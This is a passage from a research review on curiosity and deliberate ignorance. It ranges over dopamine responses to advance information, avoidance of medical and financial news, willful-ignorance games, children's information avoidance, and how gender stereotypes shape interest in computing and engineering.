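In *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards and punishments*, Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found a related separation in monkeys, whose attitudes to information about rewards and about punishments were distinct in both behaviour and neural activity. Whether a monkey wants to know about upcoming juice is therefore a poor guide to whether it wants to know about something unpleasant.

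One explanation of the asymmetry is that good news lets people enjoy a reward before it arrives. Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *The value of what's to come*, found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, followed a model's estimate of this anticipation over time. The dopamine regions of the midbrain responded when a cue changed the total pleasure people could expect from anticipation and reward. On this account, people seek information because good news makes the wait pleasant, and the information has no value of its own.

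In *Motivation as a Lens for Understanding Information-seeking Behaviors*, Shen, Helion and colleagues propose instead that another chemical, norepinephrine, promotes avoidance when anxiety outweighs the wish to know. They argue this indirectly, from norepinephrine's effect on the amygdala. The amygdala is involved in anxiety and in freezing, which is roughly the opposite of seeking information.

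Pleasant anticipation cannot explain why people look at bad news about something that has already happened. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026, *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*) scanned 38 people during a version of the gambling game in which players can learn how much more they might have won. Players chose how far to pump up a balloon and lost their points if it burst. They could then wait up to six seconds to see the balloon's limit, which was random each time.

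After winning a round, players asked to see the limit 52 percent of the time, although they nearly always found they could have won more. On a scale from −10 to 10, they rated the change in their mood at −0.42 on average after asking and +0.47 after not asking. The caudate and the dopamine regions of the midbrain were more active when players decided to look than when they decided not to. These differences were modest (about 0.4 standard deviations), and the nucleus accumbens showed no clear difference.

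So these regions do not respond only to the prospect of good news. But the players may have thought the information was useful. They asked for it more often when each pump was worth more points, and they tended to pump more in the next round after seeing that they had missed a larger win. Lau and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to check whether their choice had been reasonable.

### Whether a shared circuit makes information a reward

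Food and curiosity both activate the striatum, but this does not show that information is a reward if the striatum is also active for other reasons, such as effort, attention or preparing to act. Suppose a region is active in 80 percent of tasks that involve reward and 60 percent of tasks that do not, and that a new task is equally likely to be of either kind. Activity in the region then raises the probability that the task involves reward only from 50 to 57 percent. The balloon game gives a reason for caution, because the caudate and nucleus accumbens, both parts of the striatum, became more active when players saw that they had missed a larger win, which made them feel worse.

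Recordings from single neurons partly answer this objection. A scan may combine signals from neighbouring neurons, some responding to food and others to information, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found individual neurons that responded to both. These neurons responded differently to two targets that required the same eye movement and led to the same water, so effort and preparation do not easily explain the difference. Dopamine neurons help animals learn which actions to repeat, so their response to information could also teach a monkey to seek it.

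This makes it likely that information is a reward in the sense that animals work for it, give up juice or water for it, and learn from the prospect of it. But they may not want it for its own sake. Money is also a reward in this sense, but only because people have learned what it can buy. *To know or not to know?*, a review of animal studies, describes the stronger view that information is a primary reinforcer, meaning that, like food, it is rewarding without such learning. The recordings cannot rule out that animals have instead learned a habit of gathering information. Bussell and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made information pleasant in itself because it helped animals survive.

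The single-neuron recordings also cover only a narrow kind of information, because in all of them the animal learned about its next drink. Someone who wonders about a trivia answer, by contrast, usually expects no reward whatever the answer is. The evidence linking these two kinds of information still comes mostly from brain scans.

### Which exploration bonus the signals resemble

A reward prediction error is a learning signal, not a bonus. In an agent that learns from r_extrinsic + β·r_intrinsic, the prediction error would reflect both rewards, much as the dopamine neurons responded to both water and information. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* similarly proposes that information adds to an option's external value. The habenula recordings support a combined value at the moment of choice, even if other regions represent information and reward separately.

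The harder question is what the intrinsic part measures. For a fully trained monkey in the 2009 task, with two equally likely shapes and two equally likely drinks, the bonuses would be roughly as follows:

| Bonus | Informative target | Other target |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | near 0 | near 0 |
| Surprise | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Information gain about how the task works | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
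| Empowerment | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain about the coming drink | 1 bit, early | 1 bit, late |

A bonus for surprise predicts the wrong choice, because the drink is still a surprise after a random shape. Only a bonus for information gain about the coming drink favours the informative target, and only if later gains count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, one bit of information is worth 0.90 after one second and 0.48 after seven, so getting it six seconds earlier adds 0.42. Getting it only one second earlier, after six seconds instead of seven, adds 0.05. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that monkeys likewise valued information more when it came further ahead of the final reveal.

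But the monkeys did not value information according to how many bits it provided. An even chance of 0 or 10 cents has a standard deviation of 5 cents, and revealing the outcome provides 1 bit. A gamble that pays 0 or 10 cents a quarter of the time each and 5 cents otherwise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 cents, but revealing the outcome provides 1.5 bits. An information-gain bonus is therefore larger for the second gamble, yet both people and monkeys valued information more in gambles like the first. The information signals in the habenula and pallidum followed the same pattern. The value of information seems to depend on how far the reward may depart from its average, which fits Golman and Loewenstein's idea that people attend more to questions on which more of their happiness depends.

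A bonus of this kind would be a poor guide to exploration. It would be zero in a maze where the agent has never found a reward and expects none, which is where an agent most needs help. And because the size of each drink is random, what the monkey learns on one trial doesn't help it predict the next. An agent with the same preference could watch a random screen forever if the screen showed the agent's upcoming rewards.

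## Surveys and experiments on people who prefer not to know

An agent that valued information by how much reward was at stake, as the monkeys seem to, would open every envelope from a hospital. Many people leave some of them sealed. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets from 25 countries. They found that about 30 percent of people avoided medical information or were likely to. Their estimates for five diseases were:

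| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's | 41% | 2–81% |

We would expect this order if people avoid news they can't act on, because diabetes is manageable and Huntington's and Alzheimer's are incurable. But the Alzheimer's estimate comes from only three studies, and its interval is so wide that it excludes almost no values. The gap between Huntington's and diabetes is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, which I calculated roughly from the published intervals, so the gap could be due to chance.

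The evidence is also weaker than the total of 564,497 participants suggests, because a single American study of HIV supplied about 65 percent of them. The studies counted different things as avoidance, such as saying one would rather not know, refusing a test, putting off seeing a doctor or never coming back for a result. A person who stays away because of the doctor's bill is not avoiding information in the stricter sense that Golman and colleagues use. People with health insurance and people with higher incomes avoided slightly less, which suggests that cost explains some of the 30 percent.

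The strongest predictor of avoidance was stigma, such as the judgment a person might expect after a positive HIV test (r = 0.36). Avoidance was also higher among people who felt overloaded with information (r = 0.26), and lower among those with more confidence in managing their own health (r = −0.28) or more trust in the medical system (r = −0.25). These correlations are modest. Stigma accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in avoidance, based on only three studies, and trust accounts for about 6 percent. Gender, race and ethnicity did not predict avoidance, although all the data on race and ethnicity came from the United States.

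Across 19 studies, people who felt more threatened by a disease were on average no more likely to avoid information about it (r = 0.00). But the correlations ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, so a threat may lead some people to seek information and others to avoid it. Golman and Loewenstein's theory allows for both, because it does not specify how much attention bad news adds when a person is already worried.

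Eighty-seven percent of the studies were observational, so they cannot show whether overload makes people avoid health information or whether people who avoid it feel overloaded when they finally encounter it. Only 3 percent of all the studies were preregistered. The results also varied widely across studies. For trust, the correlations ranged from −0.73 to 0.01, so the average describes few of the studies well.

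### Five reasons to refuse an answer

A correlation with stigma or distrust does not show what a person gains by not knowing. At least five motives are possible, and they predict refusals in different circumstances:

| Motive | When the person should refuse |
|---|---|
| Protecting feelings | The news is likely to be bad, even if no decision depends on it |
| Protecting a belief | The answer may contradict the belief, even if it would be good news |
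| Keeping an excuse | One possible answer would oblige the person to give something up |
| Avoiding overload | There is too much to take in, whatever it is about |
| Having no use for the answer | The person would do the same thing whatever it was |

Someone who opposes vaccination, for example, may skip evidence that a vaccine is safe to protect a belief, since the evidence is not frightening. *Uncertainty about paternity* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2024) also adds the wish to stay impartial and the pleasure of suspense to the list, and mentions that 40 percent of Germans do not want to know their child's sex before the birth.

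### Investors who look away from losses

Login records give a fairly direct test of whether people avoid news to protect their feelings, because they show each time an investor checks an account. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied daily logins to investment accounts in 2007 and 2008, covering 1.1 million investors according to Columbia Business School. Logins fell by 9.5 percent after the stock market declined, whereas investors looking for bargains would have logged in more. Investors who held only bonds did log in more often when stocks were down, which suggests that the others had not simply lost interest in falling markets. The habit also seems to be a personal trait, since investors who avoided looking at losses in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008.

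A fall in the market gives an investor only a rough idea of how their own shares have done, so logging in might still bring bad news. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) asked whether investors also avoid losses they already know about. They used daily records of each investor's holdings from Barclays Stockbroking, a British trading platform. Investors logged in more often when a share they had recently bought was up. Among those who looked on a Saturday, the ones whose share had gained on Friday were more likely to look again on Sunday, although the market was closed and there was nothing new to see.

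In a follow-up experiment, the researchers emailed investors the recent performance of their largest stock holding and offered to pay them to answer a survey about it. Investors whose stock had risen were 20.8 percent more likely to answer than those whose stock had fallen. In a second experiment, doubling the payment raised the response rate by less than a rise in the stock did. In a third, promising more information about the stock made little difference.

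The investors who turned down this survey were avoiding having to think about the news. The email had already told them the news, so this is not information avoidance as defined here. Their behavior fits Golman and Loewenstein's assumption that a belief hurts only to the extent that a person pays attention to it. But a loss also reflects badly on whoever picked the share, so some investors may have been protecting their opinion of themselves. Neither study separates this motive from a dislike of losing money.

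Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think that people avoid answers they expect to regret learning, and that this anticipated regret grows as the answer gets closer. They interviewed representative samples of 969 Germans and 1,002 Spaniards about DNA paternity tests. On average, Germans guessed that 10 percent of fathers mistakenly believe they are their child's biological father, and Spaniards guessed 20 percent. Yet only 4 percent of fathers in each country had taken a test. Among men without children, 38 percent in Germany and 33 percent in Spain said they would take one if they had a child.

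Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero predicted this gap, reasoning that a father can easily imagine regretting either result. If it is bad, he may lose his family, and if it is good, he mistrusted his partner for nothing. The comparison supports the theory only weakly, because it sets what fathers have done against what other men say they would do about an imaginary child. Also, a father who has never doubted his paternity has not refused to find out. Risk-averse people were also more likely to prefer not to know, as the theory predicts if risk aversion and the preference not to know both come from avoiding regret.

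### The unread Stasi files

A 1991 law in reunified Germany let people read the files that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had kept on them. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) reports a representative survey of 2,317 former East Germans who were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of the 973 who thought they might have a file, only 28 percent had applied to see it.

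Hertwig and Ellerbrock gave 134 people who had chosen not to read their file a list of 15 possible reasons for that choice. The most popular, chosen by 78 percent, was that the information was not relevant to their lives. But only one of the 105 people who chose it gave no other reason, and 73 also said that a relative, friend or colleague might have been an informant.

Interviews with another 22 people suggest the same thing. One man said "relevant" or "relevance" 21 times, but he also said that learning who had informed on him could haunt him for life and destroy friendships. Another blamed the paperwork, then added almost immediately that he did not want to read who had betrayed him; he seems to have suspected a former partner. So people who call an answer useless may mean that it would hurt, and a questionnaire that allowed only one reason would not have shown this.

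Some people chose not to read their Stasi files for reasons other than protecting feelings or friendships. About 29 percent doubted that the files were accurate, and 38 percent thought it wrong to view East Germany solely in terms of the Stasi. One interviewee refused to ask reunified Germany for permission to see what he regarded as his own file. The percentages come from people who answered appeals in newspapers and on the radio, and none of the 22 interviewees reported severe abuse such as imprisonment. People who had suffered more may have felt a stronger need to know.

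### Vaccine evidence behind closed boxes

People can report the information they remember refusing, but not always the information they skipped without much thought. In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024) recorded both. They asked 1,200 Americans whether they would accept each of eight COVID-19 vaccines. On-screen boxes hid the side effects, the benefits and the probability of each, and a box opened only while the cursor was over it.

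People who opposed COVID-19 vaccination opened no boxes before 18 percent of their decisions, compared with 9 percent for neutral people and 7 percent for supporters. Opponents who looked at nothing almost always refused the vaccine. Supporters who looked at nothing accepted more often than those who looked at part of the evidence. Some opponents may have already decided to refuse whatever the boxes contained, and some supporters may have trusted the scientists enough to see no need to check.

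Fuławka and colleagues raise the possibility that the opponents were instead protecting a belief, but they did not ask about motives, so their data can't show which explanation is right. The data do count against the idea that people skipped evidence because they already knew it. Participants left some or all of the evidence unread in 46 percent of decisions about vaccines approved in the United States, and nearly as often (41 percent) for the other vaccines, which were presumably less familiar.

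People who read only part of the evidence also made different choices. Those who learned that a vaccine could cause an extreme side effect, such as blood clots, but skipped its very low probability were much more likely to refuse the vaccine. Those who skipped the often high probability of a mild side effect, such as tiredness, were more likely to accept it. In both cases, the skipped number would have counted against their choice. They may have skipped it because they were already leaning one way, but the same pattern would appear if they had no leaning and decided based on what they had read.

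### Games in which someone else may lose

In 2007, the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang designed a game to test whether people use ignorance as an excuse. The player chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves. One option gives another person $5 and the other gives that person $1, but the player does not know which is which. The player can find out for free by clicking a button.

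*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent of the original players never clicked. In 14 studies using the game, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 percent) stayed ignorant, though the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent. *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, estimates that the option to stay ignorant makes generous choices about 15.6 percentage points less common. It attributes this mainly to selfishness, because people who stay ignorant are more likely to take the larger payment.

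tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out a flaw in that reasoning. If the two arrangements are equally likely, the other person can expect $3 on average from either option. A player who has not clicked therefore has no reason to give up the extra dollar, however generous they are. Ignorance leads to the selfish choice even when its cause is boredom.

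The same flaw affects a result that seems to show people using ignorance as an excuse. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, hiding the partner's payment raised selfish choices by about 32 percentage points when the partner supported the player's own party and by about 21 points when the partner supported the other one. People who favour their own side may need the excuse more. But anyone who doesn't click to reveal the payment will tend to take the larger amount whoever the partner is, so selfish choices will rise most where people would otherwise have been most generous. About two-thirds of players stayed ignorant, whichever party the partner supported.

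To separate the motives, tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 people play three versions of the game, with and without hidden payments. In the first, players divided money between themselves and a charity. In the second, they divided it between two charities and had to choose between a fair split and an efficient one. In the third, they again divided it between two charities, but one option was better because it gave more to one charity and the same to the other. Players can use ignorance as an excuse for keeping money only in the first version, and a wish to avoid a hard choice can explain ignorance only in the first two.

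| Version | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when payments were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Self against charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Charity against charity, with a hard choice | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Charity against charity, with no hard choice | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People were about as likely to stay ignorant when their own money was not involved, so selfishness cannot fully explain the choice. In the last version, clicking would have let them give more to a charity at no cost to anyone, but 13.5 percent did not click.

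The same people played all three versions, so the researchers could sort them by their pattern of choices. Of those who stayed ignorant in the first version, 41 percent did so only in that version. About half of this group were generous when they could see the payments and selfish when they could not, as someone who wants an excuse would be. Most of the others were selfish both times, so they had no use for the information. Only about 21 percent of the ignorance in the first version therefore closely fits the excuse motive. Another 33 percent came from people who ignored the payments in every version, which suggests inattention or lack of interest, and 19 percent came from people who seemed to dislike hard choices.

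These shares are approximate because the researchers inferred motives from a handful of choices, and selfish and careless people were more likely to drop out between sessions. Some ignorance also fits none of the categories. Of the people who ever stayed ignorant, 16 percent did so only when choosing between a fair and an efficient donation, and they were unusually generous.

There is also evidence that inattention does not fully explain why people stay ignorant. In an earlier experiment by Zachary Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see the payment, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined. Inattentive people would behave this way, since they keep the default. But Grossman and Hua note that people readily override a default of ignorance when it no longer gives them an excuse. They also report that people stay ignorant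 more often under time pressure, which would fit overload but could equally be because people act more selfishly when rushed.

### When children start to avoid answers

Young children mostly do not seem to avoid information. In *Becoming an Ostrich* (2025), Radhika Santhanagopalan, Jane Risen and Katherine Kinzler tested 320 American children aged 5 to 10. In one scenario, described in the University of Chicago's *Origins of the ‘Ostrich Effect’*, children thought of their favourite and least favourite sweets and were told they could watch a video about why one of them was bad for their teeth. Five- and six-year-olds generally wanted to know. Older children were willing to watch the video about the sweets they disliked but tended to refuse the one about their favourites.

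The older children avoided information in similar scenarios about being liked, keeping a belief and keeping a preference. In the scenario about competence, however, children of all ages were willing to learn that they had done badly on a test. Santhanagopalan suggests that this is because schools teach children that they can improve with effort, so they can act on a bad mark. If so, this fits the idea that people avoid bad news mainly when they think it is useless, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

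The researchers also gave children a version of the money game with real stickers. Each child could see which of two buckets held more stickers for them, and could find out for free how many their partner would get. Older children more often chose not to find out and took the bucket that was better for them. Inattention is a less likely explanation here than in the adult studies, because older children are usually more attentive than younger ones. The older children may just have been quicker to see that they would take the bucket with more stickers for them anyway.

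In five experiments with 521 children aged 4 to 12, reported in *Multifaceted information-seeking motives in children*, even four-year-olds preferred information that was likely to be good news. This preference did not change significantly with age, while the desire for useful information and the desire to reduce uncertainty both grew stronger. These results seem to contradict the preceding account of development, but children who prefer good news may still want to hear bad news.

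The idea of refusing an answer to feel better seems to develop later. In the last of the ostrich experiments, even the youngest children avoided information when the researchers explicitly encouraged them to protect their feelings, so they were evidently able to do it but had not thought of it on their own.

### Whether preferring not to know is irrational

Turning down free information can be the better choice if knowing changes how a person feels, as in the formal theories. The usual argument that avoidance is irrational assumes that information matters only through decisions. On that assumption, there is never a reason to turn down free information, because it can improve a decision and the person can ignore it if it turns out to be useless.

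The clearest case of preferring not to know is bad news that nobody can act on. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that nobody told him his result for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Because the disease is incurable, knowing the result would have helped him little and might have caused him dread.

This defence applies to fewer people than it seems to. Diabetes, cancer and HIV are treatable, but between 24 and 32 percent of people still avoid information about them or are likely to. Knowing about an incurable disease can also affect some decisions. Someone at risk of Huntington's, which is inherited, may want to know before having children. The people who didn't read their Stasi files often said they couldn't change the past, but the files might have affected whom they trusted afterwards.

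There is only poor evidence on whether people who avoid information end up worse off. Offer and colleagues planned to analyse the effects of medical avoidance on well-being and mortality, but found too little data. In *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*, Jaaniste, Mohammed and Cowan (2025) argue that avoidance can help the parents of a seriously ill child in the short term, by giving them time to take in what they have already heard, but is likely to do harm if it persists. The distinction is sensible, because a parent who puts off a conversation for a week loses much less than one who never has it. But it rests largely on clinical experience, and Jaaniste and colleagues say that researchers have no validated way to measure such avoidance in parents.

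Not checking their accounts may both harm and protect investors. Quispe–Torreblanca and colleagues cite research from Iceland in which people could have avoided substantial penalty charges by checking their accounts more often. They also found that investors with a loss on one share traded less in their others, apparently because they were not logging in, which could mean missed opportunities. However, Sicherman and colleagues suggest that investors who look away may be protecting themselves from panic selling, since they trade less when markets fall. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

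People who stay ignorant to keep an excuse, by contrast, may benefit greatly. They keep the extra dollar and their good opinion of themselves, and other people may blame them less. The recipient is worse off, getting $1 instead of $5. Their choice to stay ignorant is arguably unfair, but it isn't obviously irrational.

Better evidence of irrationality is that people misjudge what the answer might be or how it would feel. People who overestimate how long bad news will upset them will avoid more of it than is good for them. Golman and Loewenstein's view that the extra attention fades suggests that this could happen. The Stasi interviews contain an example of people misjudging what the answer might be. Many people who feared that their file would expose a sister or a friend seem never to have considered that it might clear that person.

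## Studies of how identity shapes interest

Unlike the people who chose not to read their Stasi files, someone who sees chemistry as a subject for other people usually never considers learning about it. Psychologists have tested whether a belief about who a subject is for can put people off before they know anything else about it.

Such a belief could work in several ways. A girl who hears that girls don't care for robotics may expect to feel out of place in a robotics club, even if she is good at it. If she hears that robotics is only for geniuses, she may expect to fail even where she would be welcome. Or she may be curious but keep quiet because she worries what her friends would think of her if she asked about robots. She may also treat the belief as ordinary information. If most girls dislike an activity she has never seen, she has some reason to expect that she will dislike it too,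 just as she might trust a film review by someone with similar tastes.

In *The Brilliance–Belonging Model*, Bauer, Poddar and colleagues (2025) combine the first two. They argue that people from groups thought to lack exceptional intelligence feel they don't belong in fields thought to require it. Their definition of belonging includes feeling valued and feeling capable of succeeding, which makes the model hard to test against an account based on expected success alone.

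### A game for "really, really smart" children

In 2017, Lin Bian, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Andrei Cimpian reported four studies of children aged 5 to 7. In one, 64 six- and seven-year-olds heard about two unfamiliar games, one for children who are "really, really smart" and one for children who try really hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the game for smart children but about as interested in the other, so they were not simply less interested in new games. In another study, with 96 children, girls were less interested than boys in games for smart children at age six but not at age five.

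Bian and colleagues connected this change with a stereotype that seems to appear at the same age. They told children about a very smart person and asked them to pick that person from pictures of two men and two women. Five-year-olds of both sexes usually chose someone of their own sex. At six, boys still did so 65 percent of the time, but girls only 48 percent. They tested only 16 boys and 16 girls at each age.

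Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, repeated the picture task with 737 children in China and Britain and did not find the stereotype. Among 227 Chinese children aged about ten, 64 percent of girls and 67 percent of boys chose someone of their own sex as the smart person. Most children of both sexes also chose a man as the "really, really slow-minded" person, which would be surprising if they thought men were cleverer. The Chinese children were older than Bian's and saw different photographs, but 100 English children, with an average age of about eight, saw the original photographs and did not show the stereotype either.

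Other studies do find the stereotype. *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children* reports signs of it at about age seven. *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype* (Zhao, Setoh and colleagues, 2022) tested 731 Chinese Singaporean adults and children aged 8 to 12 with the Implicit Association Test. This test infers associations from how fast people sort words or pictures into categories. Adults and children associated brilliance with men, and the association was stronger in older children and in children whose parents shared it. The results may therefore depend on whether researchers measure quick associations or a deliberate choice between photographs.

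Li and Bates did not repeat the games, so their results cast doubt on Bian and colleagues' explanation more than on the difference in interest itself. Evidence also conflicts on whether young girls give up on science sooner than boys. Shachnai and colleagues (2022) found that girls who pretended to be a female scientist during a science activity kept at it as long as boys did, and longer than girls who had heard nothing about her. Hearing about her without pretending made no clear difference. But *Will it Sink or Float*, a preregistered study of 109 children aged 5 to 7, found no difference in persistence between girls and boys to begin with.

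### Telling girls that girls are less interested

A game for smart children might put a girl off because she doubts her ability. Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan (2021), in *Gender stereotypes about interests start early and cause gender disparities*, tried to remove that doubt by telling 50 eight-year-old girls that girls and boys did equally well at two activities. They showed the girls a closed folder for each activity and said that girls were much less interested than boys in one and as interested as boys in the other. They chose at random which folder got which description. The folders contained similar puzzles, which the girls did not see until the session was over.

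The girls were much less interested in the activity that girls supposedly disliked (d = 1.10 standard deviations). Only 10 of the 50 chose to take it home.

A second experiment tested computer science activities over video call with 122 girls and boys aged 8 and 9. Girls again preferred the activity that supposedly interested girls and boys equally (d = 0.69), and 35 percent took home the one that girls supposedly disliked. Boys rated the two activities the same and split evenly in which one they took home. Girls were less interested than boys in the activity that girls supposedly disliked (d = 0.57), while the difference for the equal-interest activity was small and could easily have been chance (d = 0.15). Master and colleagues had also predicted that girls and boys would differ in which activity they took home, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

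Children may give the answer they think an adult wants, and the researchers repeated both descriptions when they asked which folder a child would like. The boys' results offer some reassurance, because boys heard the same negative-sounding sentence and a general dislike of anything described negatively would have affected them too. In another experiment, boys were less interested in an activity when they heard that boys liked it less, so the effect is not limited to girls.

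The experiments leave unclear how the sentence affected girls' interest. Girls expected to belong less in the activity that girls supposedly disliked, and in the second experiment this statistically accounted for their lower interest. But the researchers measured belonging and did not vary it separately. A girl who has inferred that the activity is dull for people like her might also say she wouldn't fit in. The comparison sentence, that boys and girls are equally interested, may itself have been encouraging. Including an activity with no description would have shown whether one sentence lowered interest or the other raised it.

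Outside the laboratory, many children already believe that girls are less interested than boys in computer science and engineering. Master and colleagues surveyed 1,544 American pupils in grades 1 to 12 (roughly ages 6 to 18). They asked how much most girls and most boys liked each subject in separate questions, so that children were not directly comparing the two. For computer science, 51 percent rated girls' interest lower than boys', and 14 percent rated it higher. For engineering, the figures were 63 and 9 percent.

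The more strongly a girl believed that boys liked the subject more than girls did, the less interested she was in it (r = −0.25 for computer science and −0.32 for engineering). These correlations account for about 6 and 10 percent of the variation in girls' interest. Beliefs about which sex liked the subject more predicted girls' interest better than beliefs about which sex was better at it. As Master and colleagues acknowledge, a girl who dislikes coding may assume that other girls dislike it too, so the survey alone can't show that the stereotype reduces interest.

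### Computing and biology are not alike

A general belief that science is for boys would be a poor description of what American children now think. Master, Meltzoff and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence in children's gender stereotypes and motivation across STEM fields*, surveyed 2,765 pupils in New England and the South. They scored stereotypes about interest and ability from −5, most favourable to girls, to 5, most favourable to boys. The ranges below cover both kinds of stereotype:

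| School subjects | Average stereotype | Variation in pupils' own interest linked to gender |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | 0.41 to 1.13 | 3–7%, with boys more interested |
| Maths and science | −0.35 to −0.01 | 0–0.4% |
| Language arts | −0.96 to −0.81 | 2%, with girls more interested |

The same split between computing and engineering on one side and maths and science on the other appeared in elementary, middle and high school, but was smaller among the youngest pupils. American degrees follow a similar pattern, with women earning 63 percent of those in the biological sciences, 42 percent in maths and statistics, and 21 percent in computer science and engineering.

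A stereotype may make children less interested in a subject, or it may come from seeing who takes the subject. The table is consistent with both. But the table makes an explanation based only on "science" or "maths" unlikely, because whatever puts girls off engineering has little effect on their interest in science lessons.

### Feeling unlike a computer scientist

Computing is unusual in having a well-known image of the people who do it. Ehrlinger, Plant and colleagues (2017) asked 96 American students, 69 of them women, to describe the average computer scientist and rate how similar they were to that person. On a scale from 1 to 9, women averaged 2.95 and men 3.80 (d = 0.46). Both averages were below the midpoint of 5, so the men, on average, didn't see themselves as very similar to a computer scientist either.

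Women rated the average computer scientist as slightly more intelligent, logical and mathematical than men did (8.30 against 7.96), but rated themselves lower on these traits than men rated themselves (5.88 against 6.89). Women were also less interested in computing courses and careers, by 1.73 points on the same kind of scale. Feelings of similarity statistically accounted for 0.53 points of that gap, or about 30 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.22 points. Low interest in computing may also make a student feel less similar to computer scientists.

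Experiments by Sapna Cheryan and colleagues provide better evidence about cause because they changed the surroundings. Ehrlinger and colleagues report that cues suggesting computer science was a "geeky" field made women feel they belonged less and lowered their interest. The subject was the same, so such cues can matter even when nobody mentions gender or ability.

### Whether the difference in interests comes first

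The rival view is that boys and girls differ somewhat in their interests, on average, for reasons that come before any stereotype, and that the stereotypes are partly accurate. Its supporters can cite a 2009 meta-analysis of about half a million people, in which Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Armstrong found a large difference between the sexes, with men preferring to work with things and women with people (d = 0.93). If interests follow bell curves, about 82 percent of men are more interested in things, relative to people, than the average woman is. This would help explain why engineering attracts fewer women than biology does, but the difference among adults could still come from how they grew up.

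Studies of prenatal hormones provide the best evidence that upbringing alone does not explain sex differences in interests. Girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited condition, are exposed to unusually high levels of androgens before birth. On average, they play more with toys that boys typically prefer and later show more interest in occupations that men typically prefer. Their parents do not seem to encourage this. In a 2005 study by Vickie Pasterski and colleagues, parents gave daughters with the condition more encouragement to play with girls' toys than they gave unaffected daughters.

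Li and Bates tested the brilliance stereotype specifically. Boys and girls in their British samples already differed greatly in their interest in jobs such as nursing and science or engineering. But whether a child picked a photograph of a man or a woman as the smart person did not predict that child's interest in any job. This counts against the brilliance stereotype as the main cause of these differences, though a single choice is a crude measure and could miss a weak relationship. The result does not bear on stereotypes of interest, which Master and colleagues found to be the better predictor.

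Master and colleagues use their folder experiment to answer the rival view. The researchers had made up the triangle activity, so nobody could have observed that girls disliked it, yet the girls lost interest. A stereotype can therefore create a difference where none existed, even if other stereotypes began as accurate observations. A fixed difference between the sexes would also not by itself explain why women's share of computing and engineering degrees in the United States has diverged from their share of maths and science degrees since 1983. The hormone studies have limits too, because girls with the condition also differ in their medical histories, and a preference for toy trucks is very different from a preference for programming.

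In 2016, Melissa Hines and colleagues reported that girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia were less inclined than other girls to prefer objects labelled "for girls" or to copy women's choices. Hormones before birth may therefore affect interests partly by changing how much attention a child pays to such labels. The label experiments show that stereotypes can reduce interest, and the hormone studies make it likely that stereotypes are not the only cause. Neither kind of study measures how much of the actual gender difference in engineering comes from stereotypes and how much from hormones.

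### Interests that people expect to find

Some people believe that everyone has a few interests waiting to be found, and others believe that interests develop with time and effort. In 2018, Paul O'Keefe, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton studied students who identified either with science and technology or with the arts and humanities, and gave them an article from each area. Students who thought of interests as fixed were less interested in the article from outside their own area.

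In another of their experiments, some people read that interests are fixed and others read that interests are developed. Everyone then watched an entertaining video about black holes, and most found it fascinating. Next they read a difficult scientific article on the same subject, and interest fell more among those who had read that interests are fixed. They may have taken the difficulty as a sign that the subject was not for them. A reader who concluded this would stop before making the learning progress that keeps some people playing a hard game.

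The belief that interests are fixed could narrow a person's curiosity without any stereotype about a group. Someone who considers himself an arts person and thinks his interests are fixed has a reason to skip chemistry, even if he believes he would be good at it and welcome there.

### From closed folders to lifelong interests

The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a single remark, because a girl looking at a closed folder has almost nothing else to go on, while a girl who has written a few programs also knows whether she enjoyed programming. But they may underestimate the effect of a stereotype, because a child hears one sentence in the laboratory and may hear similar ones from classmates, parents and teachers for years.

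Whether small effects add up depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose a school offers four computing activities in a row, and only children who took the previous one can take the next. If half accept each time, 6.3 percent take all four. If a stereotype lowers the rate to 35 percent each time (the share of girls who took home the labelled activity in Master and colleagues' second experiment), 1.5 percent do. But if experience of the subject halves the effect after every activity, 3.3 percent do. The experiments cannot show whether the effect persists or fades, because each child chose only once.

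A child who never starts gets no experience that could correct the stereotype, so the stereotype's effect on whether children start may matter even if it would fade quickly. Master and colleagues suggest introducing girls to computer science in elementary school, before the stereotypes take hold. Testing this would require randomly assigning schools or classes to different introductions and following the children for years. The team's own data are snapshots of children of different ages, and the researchers call for studies that follow the same pupils over time.

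### Curious partisans

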